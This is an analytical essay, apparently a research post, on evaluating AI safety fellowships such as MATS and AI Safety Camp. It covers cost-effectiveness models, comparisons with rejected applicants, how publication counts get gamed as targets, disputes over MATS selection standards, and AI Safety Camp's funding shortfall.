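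The evaluation of AI Safety Camp is a serious difficulty for the argument that research output protects a programme from the meta trap. The camp's results were public and its organisers had commissioned Arb, an outside group, to evaluate it, yet Arb judged it by how many researchers it produced, as one would judge a recruiting drive. Better-qualified readers might have learned more from the papers, and Arb put direct assessment of the camp's research first on its list of further work.

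### The cost-effectiveness model

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and field-building, commissioned models meant to account for the quality of future research, though it does not necessarily endorse all their numbers. One covers student programmes. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which is a year of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them).

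For each participant, the model multiplies several factors and adds up the result over 60 years:

QARYs = E × A × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The benefit of a programme is the total of ability-adjusted scientist-years with the programme minus the total without it. The factor E converts time in other jobs into scientist-years, counting a PhD student as 0.1 of a scientist and a professor as 10. The factor A is research ability relative to the average.

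In the model's introductory example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work for 58 years. They would all work on adversarial robustness with the programme and on subjects irrelevant to safety without it. Before any other adjustment, the benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

If half of these students would have chosen adversarial robustness anyway, the benefit halves to 29 per million dollars. If nine in ten would have, it falls to 5.8. The model shows the effect of each assumption but cannot show which is true, because the counterfactual share is an input estimated by the Center's staff and people who run programmes.

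The full results are:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days, secondary-school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Undergraduate summer course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Paying a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
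| Paying a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The undergraduate stipends most resemble a research fellowship, since they went to students who had found research opportunities. In the model, they are twice as good as paying a scientist directly. The summer course, one of the Center's own programmes, did badly, so the Center did not use the model simply to advertise its work. The figures for Atlas are especially uncertain, because its organisers were too busy to discuss them.

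Relevance has the greatest influence on the results. The last two rows are based on the assumption that the money moves a scientist from a subject with no relevance to one ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and that this scientist is ten times as able as average. A year of the scientist's work therefore starts at 100 QARYs, before smaller adjustments reduce it to 84. Switching between two plausible views of which subjects matter could change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold, while the best and worst programmes in the table differ by a factor of about 70. Such a change could reverse the order of the programmes if it affected only some of them.

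The model also discounts the value of research by 20% for each year of delay, on the grounds that early work has more influence on a growing field. At that rate, research done ten years from now is worth about 11% as much as research done today. Together with allowances for inexperience and for people leaving AI, the discount cuts the estimate for the stipends from 18,000 QARYs per million dollars to 340. It affects the ranking of the programmes much less, because most of them serve students of similar ages.

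Evidence from fellows' papers could replace some of these guesses. Independent reviewers could estimate fellows' ability by comparing their work with typical machine-learning research, and safety teams could rate how relevant the topics are. Neither would show what the fellows would have worked on without the programme.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

A programme could estimate how much would have happened without it by following the applicants it narrowly rejected. If they were almost as promising as those it narrowly admitted, the difference between the two groups' later careers would be a fair estimate of what admission did. The comparison would need many pairs of applicants, and a few hundred might be enough.

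Selection is noisy enough for this to work. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers early on and again later. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. An assessor this uncertain cannot reliably distinguish two applicants a tenth of a point apart.

The formal version is a regression discontinuity design. The analyst plots applicants' outcomes against their application scores and fits a line to each side of the cut-off. If better applicants do better anyway, both lines slope upwards. The effect of admission is the jump between them at the cut-off:

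effect = expected outcome just above the cut-off − expected outcome just below it

Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome, and publication as another. A programme can often find both on public profiles without a survey. The programme would need applicants' consent or a documented legal basis for the research, because they supplied their scores and contact details for a different purpose.

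The sample has to be large. Suppose that half of those just rejected are working in AI safety after 18 months. For a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in AI safety among rejected and admitted applicants.

| Rejected applicants in AI safety | Admitted applicants in AI safety | People needed in each group |
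|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 384 |
| 50% | 65% | 167 |
| 50% | 70% | 91 |
| 50% | 80% | 36 |

These figures assume a simple comparison of the two groups. Fitting a line through the scores requires more people, because high scores and admission go together and the analysis has to separate the effect of each. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cut-off, the sample must be about four times as large.

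MATS has one clear numerical cut-off, but comparing applicants just above and below it would be a poor way to measure the programme's effect. According to the MATS selection analysis, mentors almost never ranked anyone near the bottom of the 600 or so applicants who passed it in summer 2026, so narrowly passing changed an applicant's chance of admission very little. If passing raised that chance by 5 percentage points, and the fellowship raised the chance of a safety career by 20 points, applicants just above the cut-off would be only 1 point more likely to have a safety career than those just below it. Detecting that difference would take almost 40,000 people in each group.

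The waiting list is more useful. MATS could compare the 63 or so applicants on the summer 2026 list with an equal number of the lowest-ranked applicants who received offers, preferably matching people on the same mentor's list, since mentors look for different things. This comparison would reliably detect a difference of about 24 percentage points, or about 14 with three cohorts of this size.

Many applicants on the waiting list will later do a fellowship anyway, so they will not stay a clean comparison group. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, from the same analysis, counts 569 summer 2026 applicants who had applied to MATS before, so some of those who narrowly miss one cohort will join a later one. Others will go to a different fellowship. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that over 10% of more than 600 people from nine fellowships did another fellowship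 afterwards. If a quarter of the rejected group soon get an equivalent fellowship, the measured effect shrinks by a quarter and the required sample grows by nearly 80%. The smaller effect may be the right one for a funder of MATS alone, because it allows for the other programmes that applicants can turn to.

Competition for jobs creates the opposite error, making a programme look more effective than it is. If an admitted applicant gets a post that the rejected one would otherwise have won, the comparison counts one success and one failure, although the field has gained nobody. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If there are too few junior posts for them, a study of near misses could make every programme look effective even if the programmes mostly change who gets the jobs. Only employers could supply evidence of whether this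 is happening.

Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including MATS, AI Safety Camp and ERA, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. She used AI to search for the information and checked each figure herself. In response, ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, published an impact assessment it had used in a funding application and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort. Such comparisons are common in other fields, and economists and sociologists have used them to study research grants and start-up accelerators.

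Record-keeping may be part of the reason. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes many organisations that send every rejected applicant the same letter, however close they came to being accepted. A programme that also keeps no record of who came close would have to identify those applicants from old scores.

Kidd had stronger objections to a randomised trial, which another commenter proposed. MATS would have to give some places by lottery, and its volunteer mentors want to work with the best applicants. He also thought that with only a few years until very capable AI, MATS should not accept a weaker cohort or a long wait for results. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to following up people MATS has already turned down. MATS could begin with applicants for winter 2024–25, for whom the 18 months have already passed.

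A commenter who had worked with ML4Good expected the best three participants in a cohort of 15 to have more impact than the other twelve combined, but he could learn nothing about those three from a study of applicants who narrowly missed a place. When another commenter made a similar point about outstanding applicants, Thomas-Walters replied that they are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to those near the cutoff. Neither claim has been tested. A funder could use a study of applicants near the cutoff to help decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not to establish whether the programme should exist.

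Such a study could also judge the research itself. Kidd suggested that a panel of experts might rate what fellows produce by the end of the programme, as an early indication of impact. The panel could also rate the best work near misses did in the same months, without knowing who had been admitted. The gap between the two groups' ratings would estimate R − F for fellows near the admission cutoff, and their later careers would help estimate L. Because mentors contribute to fellows' papers but not to those of the near misses, MATS would still have to subtract the value of the mentors' time.

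## What happens when publication becomes the target

Counting papers is much easier than judging them, so programmes, employers and funders all have a reason to use the count as a proxy for useful research. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

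Even if nobody games a count, noise can make it less useful than the people relying on it expect. Gaming is a separate problem and needs a different remedy.

### Selecting on a noisy count

Suppose a project's count X is the sum of its value V and noise N, each measured relative to the average project. The noise covers everything that affects publication but not value, such as a lenient reviewer, a fashionable topic or an experiment that happened to finish before the deadline.

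The best straight-line prediction of V from X has a slope of Cov(V, X)/Var(X). If the noise is independent of value, Cov(V, X) equals Var(V), and Var(X) equals Var(V) + Var(N). If V and N also follow normal distributions, a project with a count of x has an expected value of

E[V | X = x] = x × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(N))

With standard deviations of 1 for value and 2 for noise, the variances are 1 and 4, and the fraction is one fifth. A project 2 units above average on the count therefore has an expected value only 0.4 above average, with the other 1.6 due to noise. The project still has about a one in three chance of being worse than average.

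Selecting on the count still helps. A funder who funded the top 5% of projects by count would get an average value of 0.92, compared with 2.06 if they could see value directly. In this model, stricter selection always raises the expected value, though by much less than it raises the count.

Judgments of fellows seem to be very noisy. In a discussion of *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a commenter involved in running MATS wrote that fellows' contributions had repeatedly turned out better or worse than the team expected, even after staff had reviewed their research plans.

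### When fellows respond to the count

Averaging over many projects reduces noise. If the errors in 100 projects are independent, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.2, compared with 2 for a single project. Luck therefore distorts a programme's total much less than it distorts one fellow's record.

Gaming does not average out, because everybody responds to the same incentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fellow can spend three months on one ambitious project or two easy ones. The ambitious project has a 30% chance of success and would be worth 10 units. Each easy project has a 90% chance and would be worth 1 unit. If failed projects are worth nothing, the choice looks like this:

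| Choice | Expected papers | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| One ambitious project | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Two easy projects | 1.8 | 1.8 |

A fellow who needs papers will choose the easy projects. If all the fellows do this, the programme's paper count rises sixfold while the value of its research falls by 40%. A larger cohort makes the count more precise, but the count is still misleading.

Nobody in this example has cheated or written a bad paper, and the fellow may sincerely believe the easy projects are worthwhile. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), call the statistical effect "regressional" and reserve "adversarial" for cases where people exploit a measure for their own ends. Much of the pressure in a fellowship is milder than "adversarial" suggests, but it distorts the count in the same way.

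### Pressure at each stage of a fellowship

The pressure to publish begins before the programme, because MATS's reviewers have scored applicants on their publication records. Those records were the best predictor of later publication in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0.

*Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026), from the MATS selection analysis, measures prediction by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a fellow who published a higher rank than one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5. In cohort 8.0, 10 fellows had published and 11 had not, which makes 110 possible pairs. An AUC of 0.777 means the model ranked about 85 of them correctly.

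| Cohort | Fellows in the model | Had published | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 0.724 | 0.544 to 0.883 |
| 7.0 | 26 | 18 | 0.757 | 0.542 to 0.944 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 0.777 | 0.564 to 0.969 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 13 | 0.753 | 0.593 to 0.882 |

These in-sample figures are probably too high, and the lower bound of every interval is only slightly above 0.5. Moderate predictive accuracy is plausible, but the table cannot show whether accuracy has improved.

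The analysis recommends keeping a similar question about publications in the next application rubric because the feature carries a "consistent signal". The reasoning can become circular. Suppose 80% of fellows with earlier papers publish again, compared with 50% of the others. If MATS raises the share of fellows with earlier papers from 40% to 70%, the cohort's publication rate rises from 62% to 71%, even though no fellow has become more productive. MATS could then cite the higher rate as evidence that the new selection rule works.

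The rule may still be sensible. Finishing a paper takes persistence and some technical skill, both useful in safety research. But an earlier paper can also reflect a well-connected supervisor or a preference for subjects that reviewers like. To tell these apart, MATS would have to check whether publication records predict something other than publication, such as blind ratings of how useful the fellow's research is.

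Once admitted, fellows have their own reasons to want a paper. Rocket and colleagues reported that, at the end of the programme, over 60% of fellows in winter 2023–24 still saw their publication record as an obstacle. Employers told MATS that they trust a colleague's endorsement more than a list of papers, but a fellow without well-connected colleagues may have little else to show an employer.

The short main programme favours work that produces visible results quickly. All 98 fellows contributed to the poster session at the end of the summer 2025 programme (MATS, 2025). A mentor who wants a fellow to have something to present there has a reason to offer a project with a clear first experiment.

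The extension relieves some of this pressure by giving fellows time to finish work they can show, as *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes. But fellows have to apply for it based on their work so far, and MATS's *Winter 2024* reports an acceptance rate of 72% for that programme's extension. A fellow who spent ten weeks discovering that a question was badly posed might have learned a lot and still have a weak application.

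MATS then posts its total papers and citations on its home page, where funders and future applicants can see them. Publication can become the target even if nobody cares more about papers than about safety, as long as each person expects someone later in the process to look at the record.

### The dispute over selection at MATS

In November 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives too little status to people who start organisations and train others. He wrote that mentor applications were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, but the research talent MATS deployed was growing only 1.25-fold. He dismissed the worry that rapid growth would lower the field's quality, arguing that grantmakers and programmes such as MATS could keep their standards high.

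Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, replied that growth makes standards harder to enforce. People who want places and grants learn what the evaluators look for, so every test of talent becomes less reliable. He compared the result to a used-car market in which only the sellers know about the defects. He added that elite universities had faced pressure to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

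Kidd answered that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants. Habryka found this alarming. He thought the median fellow had obviously got worse at contributing to AI safety over the last few cohorts. He claimed that half the fellows finishing a programme "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all". He allowed that they might be better at machine learning, but thought MATS had become a target for people optimising their applications.

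Kidd defended MATS by citing its selectivity and measures of technical ability. MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). The acceptance rate for mentors had fallen from 100% to 27%. He also said that mentors' ratings of fellows, job placements and coding test scores had consistently improved, though he had no plots ready.

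#### Selectivity

Habryka replied that a falling acceptance rate was the premise of his argument. Whether the falling rate also supports Kidd depends on why the count is unreliable. In the noise model above, with an unchanged pool of applicants, fellows average 0.49 above the typical applicant when the top 33% are accepted and 0.95 above when the top 4.3% are, so stricter selection would have nearly doubled the gain.

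But the applicant pool has changed. Suppose 150 people apply for 50 places, and 60 of the applicants are capable and care deeply about the problem. Three years later, 2,300 people apply for 100 places, including 200 such people and several hundred others with better publication records but little interest in safety. If the programme selects on publication records, the people it most wants could easily make up a smaller share of its fellows, even though it now rejects more than 95% of applicants. When another commenter pressed him, Kidd accepted that the acceptance rate was not counter-evidence by itself.

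#### Ratings, placements and test scores

The mentors' ratings would be better evidence, but they don't rise steadily from cohort 6.0 onwards in the later MATS selection analysis. Kidd may have been thinking of earlier cohorts or only of technical ratings, and mentors may have become stricter. Either way, the published averages don't prove him right.

Habryka had asked for ratings broken down by mentor. He guessed that the scores were rising because MATS had added mentors who mainly wanted skill in machine learning. Kidd replied that this was "basically correct". He wrote that more and more mentors cared mainly about how well fellows carry out research and less about their knowledge of AI safety strategy. He saw this as an advantage and added that most of the technical mentors Habryka rated highly seemed to share this priority and to think that fellows could learn strategy and research taste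 on the job.

That concession narrows the dispute considerably. Better ratings from such mentors would show that fellows had become better at what the mentors wanted. Habryka already accepted that they might have. He was asking whether the mentors wanted the right things, and we can't learn that from their ratings.

Coding scores have a similar weakness. A programme with more applicants can raise its fellows' average score by using the test to select them. Among MATS fellows, these scores have also had almost no relationship with mentors' evaluations.

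Placements are more useful, because they bear on several commenters' fear that field-building leads people into capabilities work. One commenter helped recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020, and their clearest effect on anyone was that a participant left an unrelated job to work on AI capabilities at OpenAI. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni were working on capabilities at leading AI companies. About 80% worked on AI safety, and 27% of that group, or 22% of all alumni, did so at for-profit companies. If his estimate is right, few fellows openly use MATS as a route into capabilities work. Critics who think safety teams mostly make the companies look responsible would still count many of the 22% as a loss, and one commenter said they would find the figure very alarming.

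#### What fellows know about the risk

Kidd rejected the claim that half of fellows could not explain the risk, but he expected that the average fellow now spent much more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than three years earlier. MATS had tried workshops and reading groups on strategy, but they attracted less interest than its seminars.

Someone who took part in both cohort 4.0 and cohort 8.0 said that some fellows in 8.0 seemed never to have thought seriously about existential risk, but that most were very concerned about it and a significant minority had preordered a new book on the subject by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. This participant guessed that quality had fallen slightly, though the earlier cohort had more people who were very incompetent as well as more who were very impressive.

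If that impression is accurate, both sides may be partly right. Selecting on test scores and papers could remove the weakest applicants while excluding unusual people with few credentials. The average participant would then be stronger, but the best few would be less remarkable. However, one person's memory of two cohorts is weak evidence for this. Another commenter offered a simpler explanation for the loss of commitment, which is that the first programmes drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, leaving fewer of them to apply each time.

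The participant also suggested testing applicants, without internet access, on basic alignment questions such as why training might lead an AI system to seek power. Applicants would soon learn the expected answers if admission depended on them. MATS could avoid this by giving the questions to a random sample of fellows on the last day, with no consequences for anyone, and having readers grade the answers without seeing names. This would take a few hours and show whether Habryka's estimate of "half" was close.

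### Were the projects shallow?

At the latest poster session, a MATS mentor had the impression that a large majority of projects were "shallow" investigations, and saw few that were even heading towards deep scientific work. The mentor granted that three months is a short time for such work, but added that even when mentors want fellows to think carefully, fellows' careers benefit most from "legible projects", whose results outsiders can easily recognise.

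The mentor described an alternative from their own 2017 internship with the researcher Owain Evans, when they spent most of three months thinking about AI safety. They wrote some blog posts that would not have impressed a stranger, but believed the time had led them to think more deeply afterwards. For their most recent MATS cohort, they therefore picked people who seemed happy to think for the whole period without feeling pressure to produce something.

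Kidd's figures on ratings and placements do not rebut this charge. Mentors who designed a project around a quick experiment will probably rate a fellow highly for completing it, and an employer may hire the fellow for the same reason. A better answer is that most fellows continue for at least six months through the extension. When someone worried that competition for extension funding left fellows no time for strategy, Kidd replied that the pressure might now be modest, because MATS had accepted 75% of all fellows into the latest extension.

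The charge is also far from proven. The mentor admitted to only skimming the posters, and a poster is a poor format for an idea that does not yet have results. Some shallow-looking projects also turn out to be useful. A simple experiment that shows a safeguard failing may help a company more than a deep theory that nobody can test. The mentor's own example comes from a successful alumnus, and people who spent three months thinking and got nowhere are less likely to write about it.

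One person with no technical background who had considered applying thought that most mentors wanted to test very specific hypotheses. This person would have liked a stream for thinking, writing and being challenged until a thesis emerged. If many such people don't apply, the emphasis on legible research already affects who applies, and comparing fellows with one another won't detect that effect.

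Another critic claimed, more harshly, that MATS had dropped nearly all its mentors working on the real problems of alignment in favour of people working on "useless but easy" ones. Kidd explained that the complaint concerned two mentors, that both did important research, and that MATS had drawn on expert advisers and feedback from fellows in making the decision. The critic accepted the correction, called their original comment cruel, and praised how MATS was run. They still thought a programme should not excuse its priorities by deferring to a committee, since most of the field might be making the same mistake.

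That last point is hard to answer with any publication record. If the whole field prefers tractable problems to important ones, peer reviewers will still accept the papers, other researchers will cite them and employers will hire their authors. One commenter traced the difficulty to the lack of a market. A start-up eventually learns whether customers will pay, while an AI safety nonprofit mostly hears from funders, AI companies and a small professional community around San Francisco Bay. Kidd's remedies were mentors chosen to widen the range of research, advisers with divergent views, and rules on conflicts of interest. These should help as long as the dissenters have real influence over which projects go ahead.

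### Evidence from other sciences

Other fields have rewarded publication for much longer, and the results do not all favour the critics.

Australia is the best-known national case. In the 1990s its government began distributing part of universities' research money according to how much they published. Linda Butler's *Explaining Australia's Increased Share of ISI Publications* (2003) found that the country's share of papers in a major citation index had grown by about 25% in a decade. Much of the growth was in lower-impact journals, and Butler concluded that universities had responded to a formula that paid the same for a weak paper as for a strong one.

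Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström (2017) repeated the analysis with a longer series in *Perverse Effects of Output-Based Research Funding?* and reached the opposite conclusion. Australia's output and citation impact had both increased after the change, and they argued that any effect of the policy on quality was positive. Neither analysis could show what would have happened without the formula, so other reforms could explain some of the improvement. Still, the case no longer supports the simple claim that counting papers ruins research. Paying for papers may have encouraged people who had published little to finish good work.

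Citations are themselves a proxy for research quality, but structural biology is a rare field where quality can be measured without them. Biologists deposit the protein structures they work out in a shared database, along with measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these measures to study competition to publish first. Structures that looked more important in advance attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster and less accurately. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that the race caused some of the loss in accuracy. AI safety fellows also work on popular questions where another team may publish within weeks.

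Some psychology journals review a study's plan and agree to publish the study before anyone knows the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 of these studies with a random sample of 152 ordinary ones. Ordinary papers reported support for their first hypothesis 96% of the time, compared with 44% for papers accepted in advance. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses when a journal has already accepted the plan, so bias may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a fellowship that counts only completed papers will learn too little about ideas that failed.

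The study most relevant to the length of a fellowship is *Incentives and Creativity* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, 2011). It compared 73 investigators funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute, an American funder, supports biologists for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction, while the government grants have shorter terms and more closely defined projects. The institute's investigators published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment.

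The institute gave its scientists more money and prestige as well as more freedom, and matching on past achievement cannot remove every difference in talent. Its investigators had also already proved themselves, unlike most fellows. But more successes alongside more failures is what one would expect when people can safely take risks. A fellowship that wanted the same effect would have to judge fellows later and be more tolerant of a failed first project.

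### Papers written with AI

Language models have changed how much work a paper requires. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) studied about two million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024, using statistical traces in the text to estimate when each author began writing with a language model. Authors who started using one then posted about a third more papers on a server used mainly by physicists and computer scientists, and over 50% more on servers for biology and social science.

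The same study found that good prose had become a worse guide to good research. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without a language model, but a lower chance among papers written with one. The method can misclassify authors, and productive researchers may have adopted the tools sooner, although comparing each author before and after adoption reduces that problem. The data end well before October 2026, and AI systems have since taken over more of the coding and analysis as well as the writing.

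How much a finished paper now shows about its author's ability depends on which researchers AI tools help most. Suppose that half of all fellows are strong researchers, and that 60% of the strong ones and 20% of the others would finish a paper without AI. An employer who sees a paper can then be 75% confident that its author is strong. If AI raises these rates to 90% and 75%, the employer can be only 55% confident. If AI mostly helped the strong researchers, the employer's confidence could rise instead.

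AI assistance need not make research less valuable. A method for detecting deception in an AI model is just as useful if a coding assistant wrote most of the code. AI could therefore increase fellowships' contribution to research while making papers a worse guide to the fellows' own ability. If a programme uses one publication total to measure both, readers can't see this difference from the total.

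The MATS selection analysis, apparently mostly the work of an AI system, is a small example. Its dozens of reports are orderly, but *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives its samples as roughly 50 to 80 fellows, while the table beside that text shows between 21 and 87. A careful reader can find the mistake in a minute. Ten years ago, this much analysis alone would have been fair evidence that somebody had spent weeks with the data and knew the sample sizes by heart.

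Kidd thought that mentors might again put more weight on strategic understanding as AI systems replaced or supplemented people who mainly run experiments. MATS's new tests of reasoning and research taste for the winter 2027 cohort are consistent with this, though applicants will learn to prepare for these tests too.

Peer reviewers are also under strain. NeurIPS received fewer than 10,000 submissions in 2020 and more than 21,000 in 2025, partly because the field had grown. Pangram Labs estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another leading conference. The company sells software for detecting AI text, so it has an interest in finding it. But if its estimate is even half right, acceptance at a conference no longer guarantees that several experts have thought hard about a paper.

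### Measures that are harder to game

A programme could have experts review a random sample of its projects without knowing who did them or how the mentors rated them. The sample must include projects that never led to a paper. Otherwise the review would miss projects such as one where a fellow spent three months showing that a popular idea was confused, and it would reward the programme for avoiding such work.

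Reviews would cost a large fellowship relatively little. If three reviewers each spent five hours on each of 40 projects, the 600 hours of work would cost $90,000 at $150 an hour, or about 4% of the stipends for 120 fellows at MATS's winter 2027 rate. Finding independent reviewers would be harder than paying them, because many of the best ones already mentor fellows or advise MATS. The field is also small, so reviewers would often recognise the work.

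Experts also disagree. For the 2021 NeurIPS conference, Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. They reported that the committees reached different decisions on 23% of them, and that about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process. If a single reviewer's rating is as noisy as the count in the earlier example, averaging three reviewers' ratings raises the share of variation that reflects real value from 20% to 43%, and averaging nine raises it to 69%. A programme can tolerate this much noise when comparing cohorts, where errors average out, but it should not use three ratings to decide one fellow's career.

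If reviewers share a bias, averaging their ratings will not remove it. MATS could ask its critics to nominate a third of the panel and publish those nominees' ratings separately. If Habryka's nominees and MATS's own advisers rated the same projects and agreed that most were useful, the charge of shallowness would be much weaker. If they disagreed, funders would at least know which projects to examine and could read the reviewers' reasons.

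Good presentation helps a paper less in replication, because the experiment has to work again. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues published an attempt to repeat 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, using samples about five times as large as the originals on average. They found a significant effect in the same direction for 13, and the effects were on average about half the original size. If a fresh implementation of a machine-learning paper took an engineer a month, ten replications would take most of a working year. Replication would also favour safe results, since a trivial finding replicates as well as an important one.

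Later use of fellows' work is closer to what a funder wants to know. Two years after a cohort, an evaluator could ask which safety teams had adopted a fellow's method, and which regulators or companies had changed a rule because of a fellow's memo. This would be hard for fellows to fake, but a programme with many friends in the field could collect generous testimonials, so the evaluator should ask for the code, document or decision that changed. The main drawback is delay, since MATS would have admitted about six more cohorts before the answers arrived.

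## Whether results change funding and programme design

A fellowship's research can protect it from the meta trap only if somebody judges that research and then changes the programme or stops funding it. AI Safety Camp nearly closed in 2024 for lack of money, while MATS has grown almost every year. In both cases, opinions about research affected some decisions, but funders mostly relied on other evidence.

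### AI Safety Camp runs out of money

In January 2024, the camp's organisers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, warned in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they could not run a tenth edition without new funding. They were running the ninth as volunteers, with 130 participants on 26 projects.

AI Safety Camp's funding shortage began for a reason unrelated to research. Some of the camp's earlier grants had come from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The organisers wrote in their funding case that they had frozen $255,000 in case FTX's creditors reclaimed it. They had another $99,000, but could spend it only on stipends. A minimal tenth edition would cost $58,000 and a normal one $313,000.

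Grantmakers could have filled the gap. Oliver Habryka assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund and advised against a grant, explaining why in a comment on the AI Safety Camp appeal. Almost none of the research leads or their teams excited him. He considered funding only the ones he liked, but decided there were too few. He still approved of the fund's grants to earlier camps, but he thought the research leads had become markedly worse since 2021, so he did not want to rely on those camps' record.

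Habryka knew the field, judged the research and advised against a grant, which is roughly what the case for fellowships requires of an evaluator. However, he judged plans before the projects had any results, so the results could not have affected his decision. The organisers also learned little from his verdict at first. Until he posted his comment, they could only tell donors that a busy evaluator had guessed he was not very interested in most of the projects.

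The lack of a grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder, is much weaker evidence about the research. Ellen wrote that the camp had not applied to the funder's regular programmes because the camp did not fit them. It had sent a brief request in early 2023 to replace the FTX money, without success. Ellen also suspected that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had not helped.

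### The dispute over eight papers

A commenter on the AI Safety Camp appeal thought there was a better than 30% chance that funders had a good reason to say no. The commenter noted that the camp's own list had only two papers from after 2021, one in what the commenter considered a second-tier journal and the other at a conference workshop. The commenter also questioned Ellen's judgement of research, because he had promoted essays that several researchers had dismissed, which argued that nobody can keep advanced AI under control. Ellen admitted that some of the essays were too unpolished to share but defended the argument. Linsefors pointed out that she, not Ellen, had accepted most of the camp's projects.

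Lucius Bushnaq, a former participant who had given the camp €5,000, replied that the list had only eight papers going back to the first camp in 2018, so the rate had not fallen much. There were six papers in the first four years and two in the next two, a drop from 1.5 a year to 1. If each paper had been equally likely to appear in any of the six years, the last two years would have had two papers or fewer about 47% of the time. The list is too short to show whether the camp got worse.

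Bushnaq added that paper output does not track how good the camp is. Linsefors agreed that most of its value comes from what participants learn, and noted that alumni had published a good deal of later work not on the list. Ellen would treat papers as part of a "sanity check", and would worry if later editions led to relatively fewer papers, grants and jobs.

These are reasonable replies for a part-time programme that takes beginners. But if a short list of papers doesn't count against the camp, the organisers couldn't treat a long list as more than weak evidence that it works. They would then have to defend the camp by its effect on people, as other recruiting programmes do, and would give up most of the protection against the meta trap that research output was supposed to provide.

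One exchange did concern the content of the research. Ellen pointed the commenter to a list of about 50 outputs from past camps. The commenter lacked the time and expertise to review them, but assessed one post that cited their own work. They thought it slightly worse than something they had written in nine person-weeks, which was not quite good enough to publish. They estimated that the camp's team had spent 24 person-weeks on the post. A team member put it at 12 to 15, much of it spent learning the subject. The commenter could judge the post but not how much work it had taken, and a funder needs to know both.

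The commenter also objected that the organisers had commissioned Arb's assessment of the camp. Someone in the discussion argued that evaluators very rarely publish strongly negative findings about people who pay them. Linsefors answered that this was a single payment, and that she and Ellen had asked for an honest evaluation. The critic thought this helped only a little, because evaluators still feel indebted to a client and must consider their other clients. Ellen agreed, and advised readers to take the assessment "with a grain of salt". Misha Yagudin, who co-wrote it, had taken part in early camps, though the main evaluator, Sam Holton, had no connection with them.

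Bushnaq asked who else would have commissioned the evaluation. A funder deciding whether to support the camp could have, and the evaluators would then have had less reason to please the organisers.

### How the camp survived

By the end of April 2024 the organisers had announced a tenth edition. The camp has continued on modest sums from several sources.

| Edition | Known funding | Projects |
|---|---|---|
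| 9th (early 2024) | $99,000 for stipends, nothing for salaries | 26 |
| 10th (early 2025) | $65,500 through Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grantors | 32 |
| 11th (early 2026) | Donations, plus an offer from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to match up to $110,000 | 27 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not give the tenth AI Safety Camp a main grant. According to the camp's funding case for the following year, the fund's feedback was one enthusiastic endorsement and an explanation that about 100 projects were competing for less money. Neither comment could have helped the organisers choose better projects.

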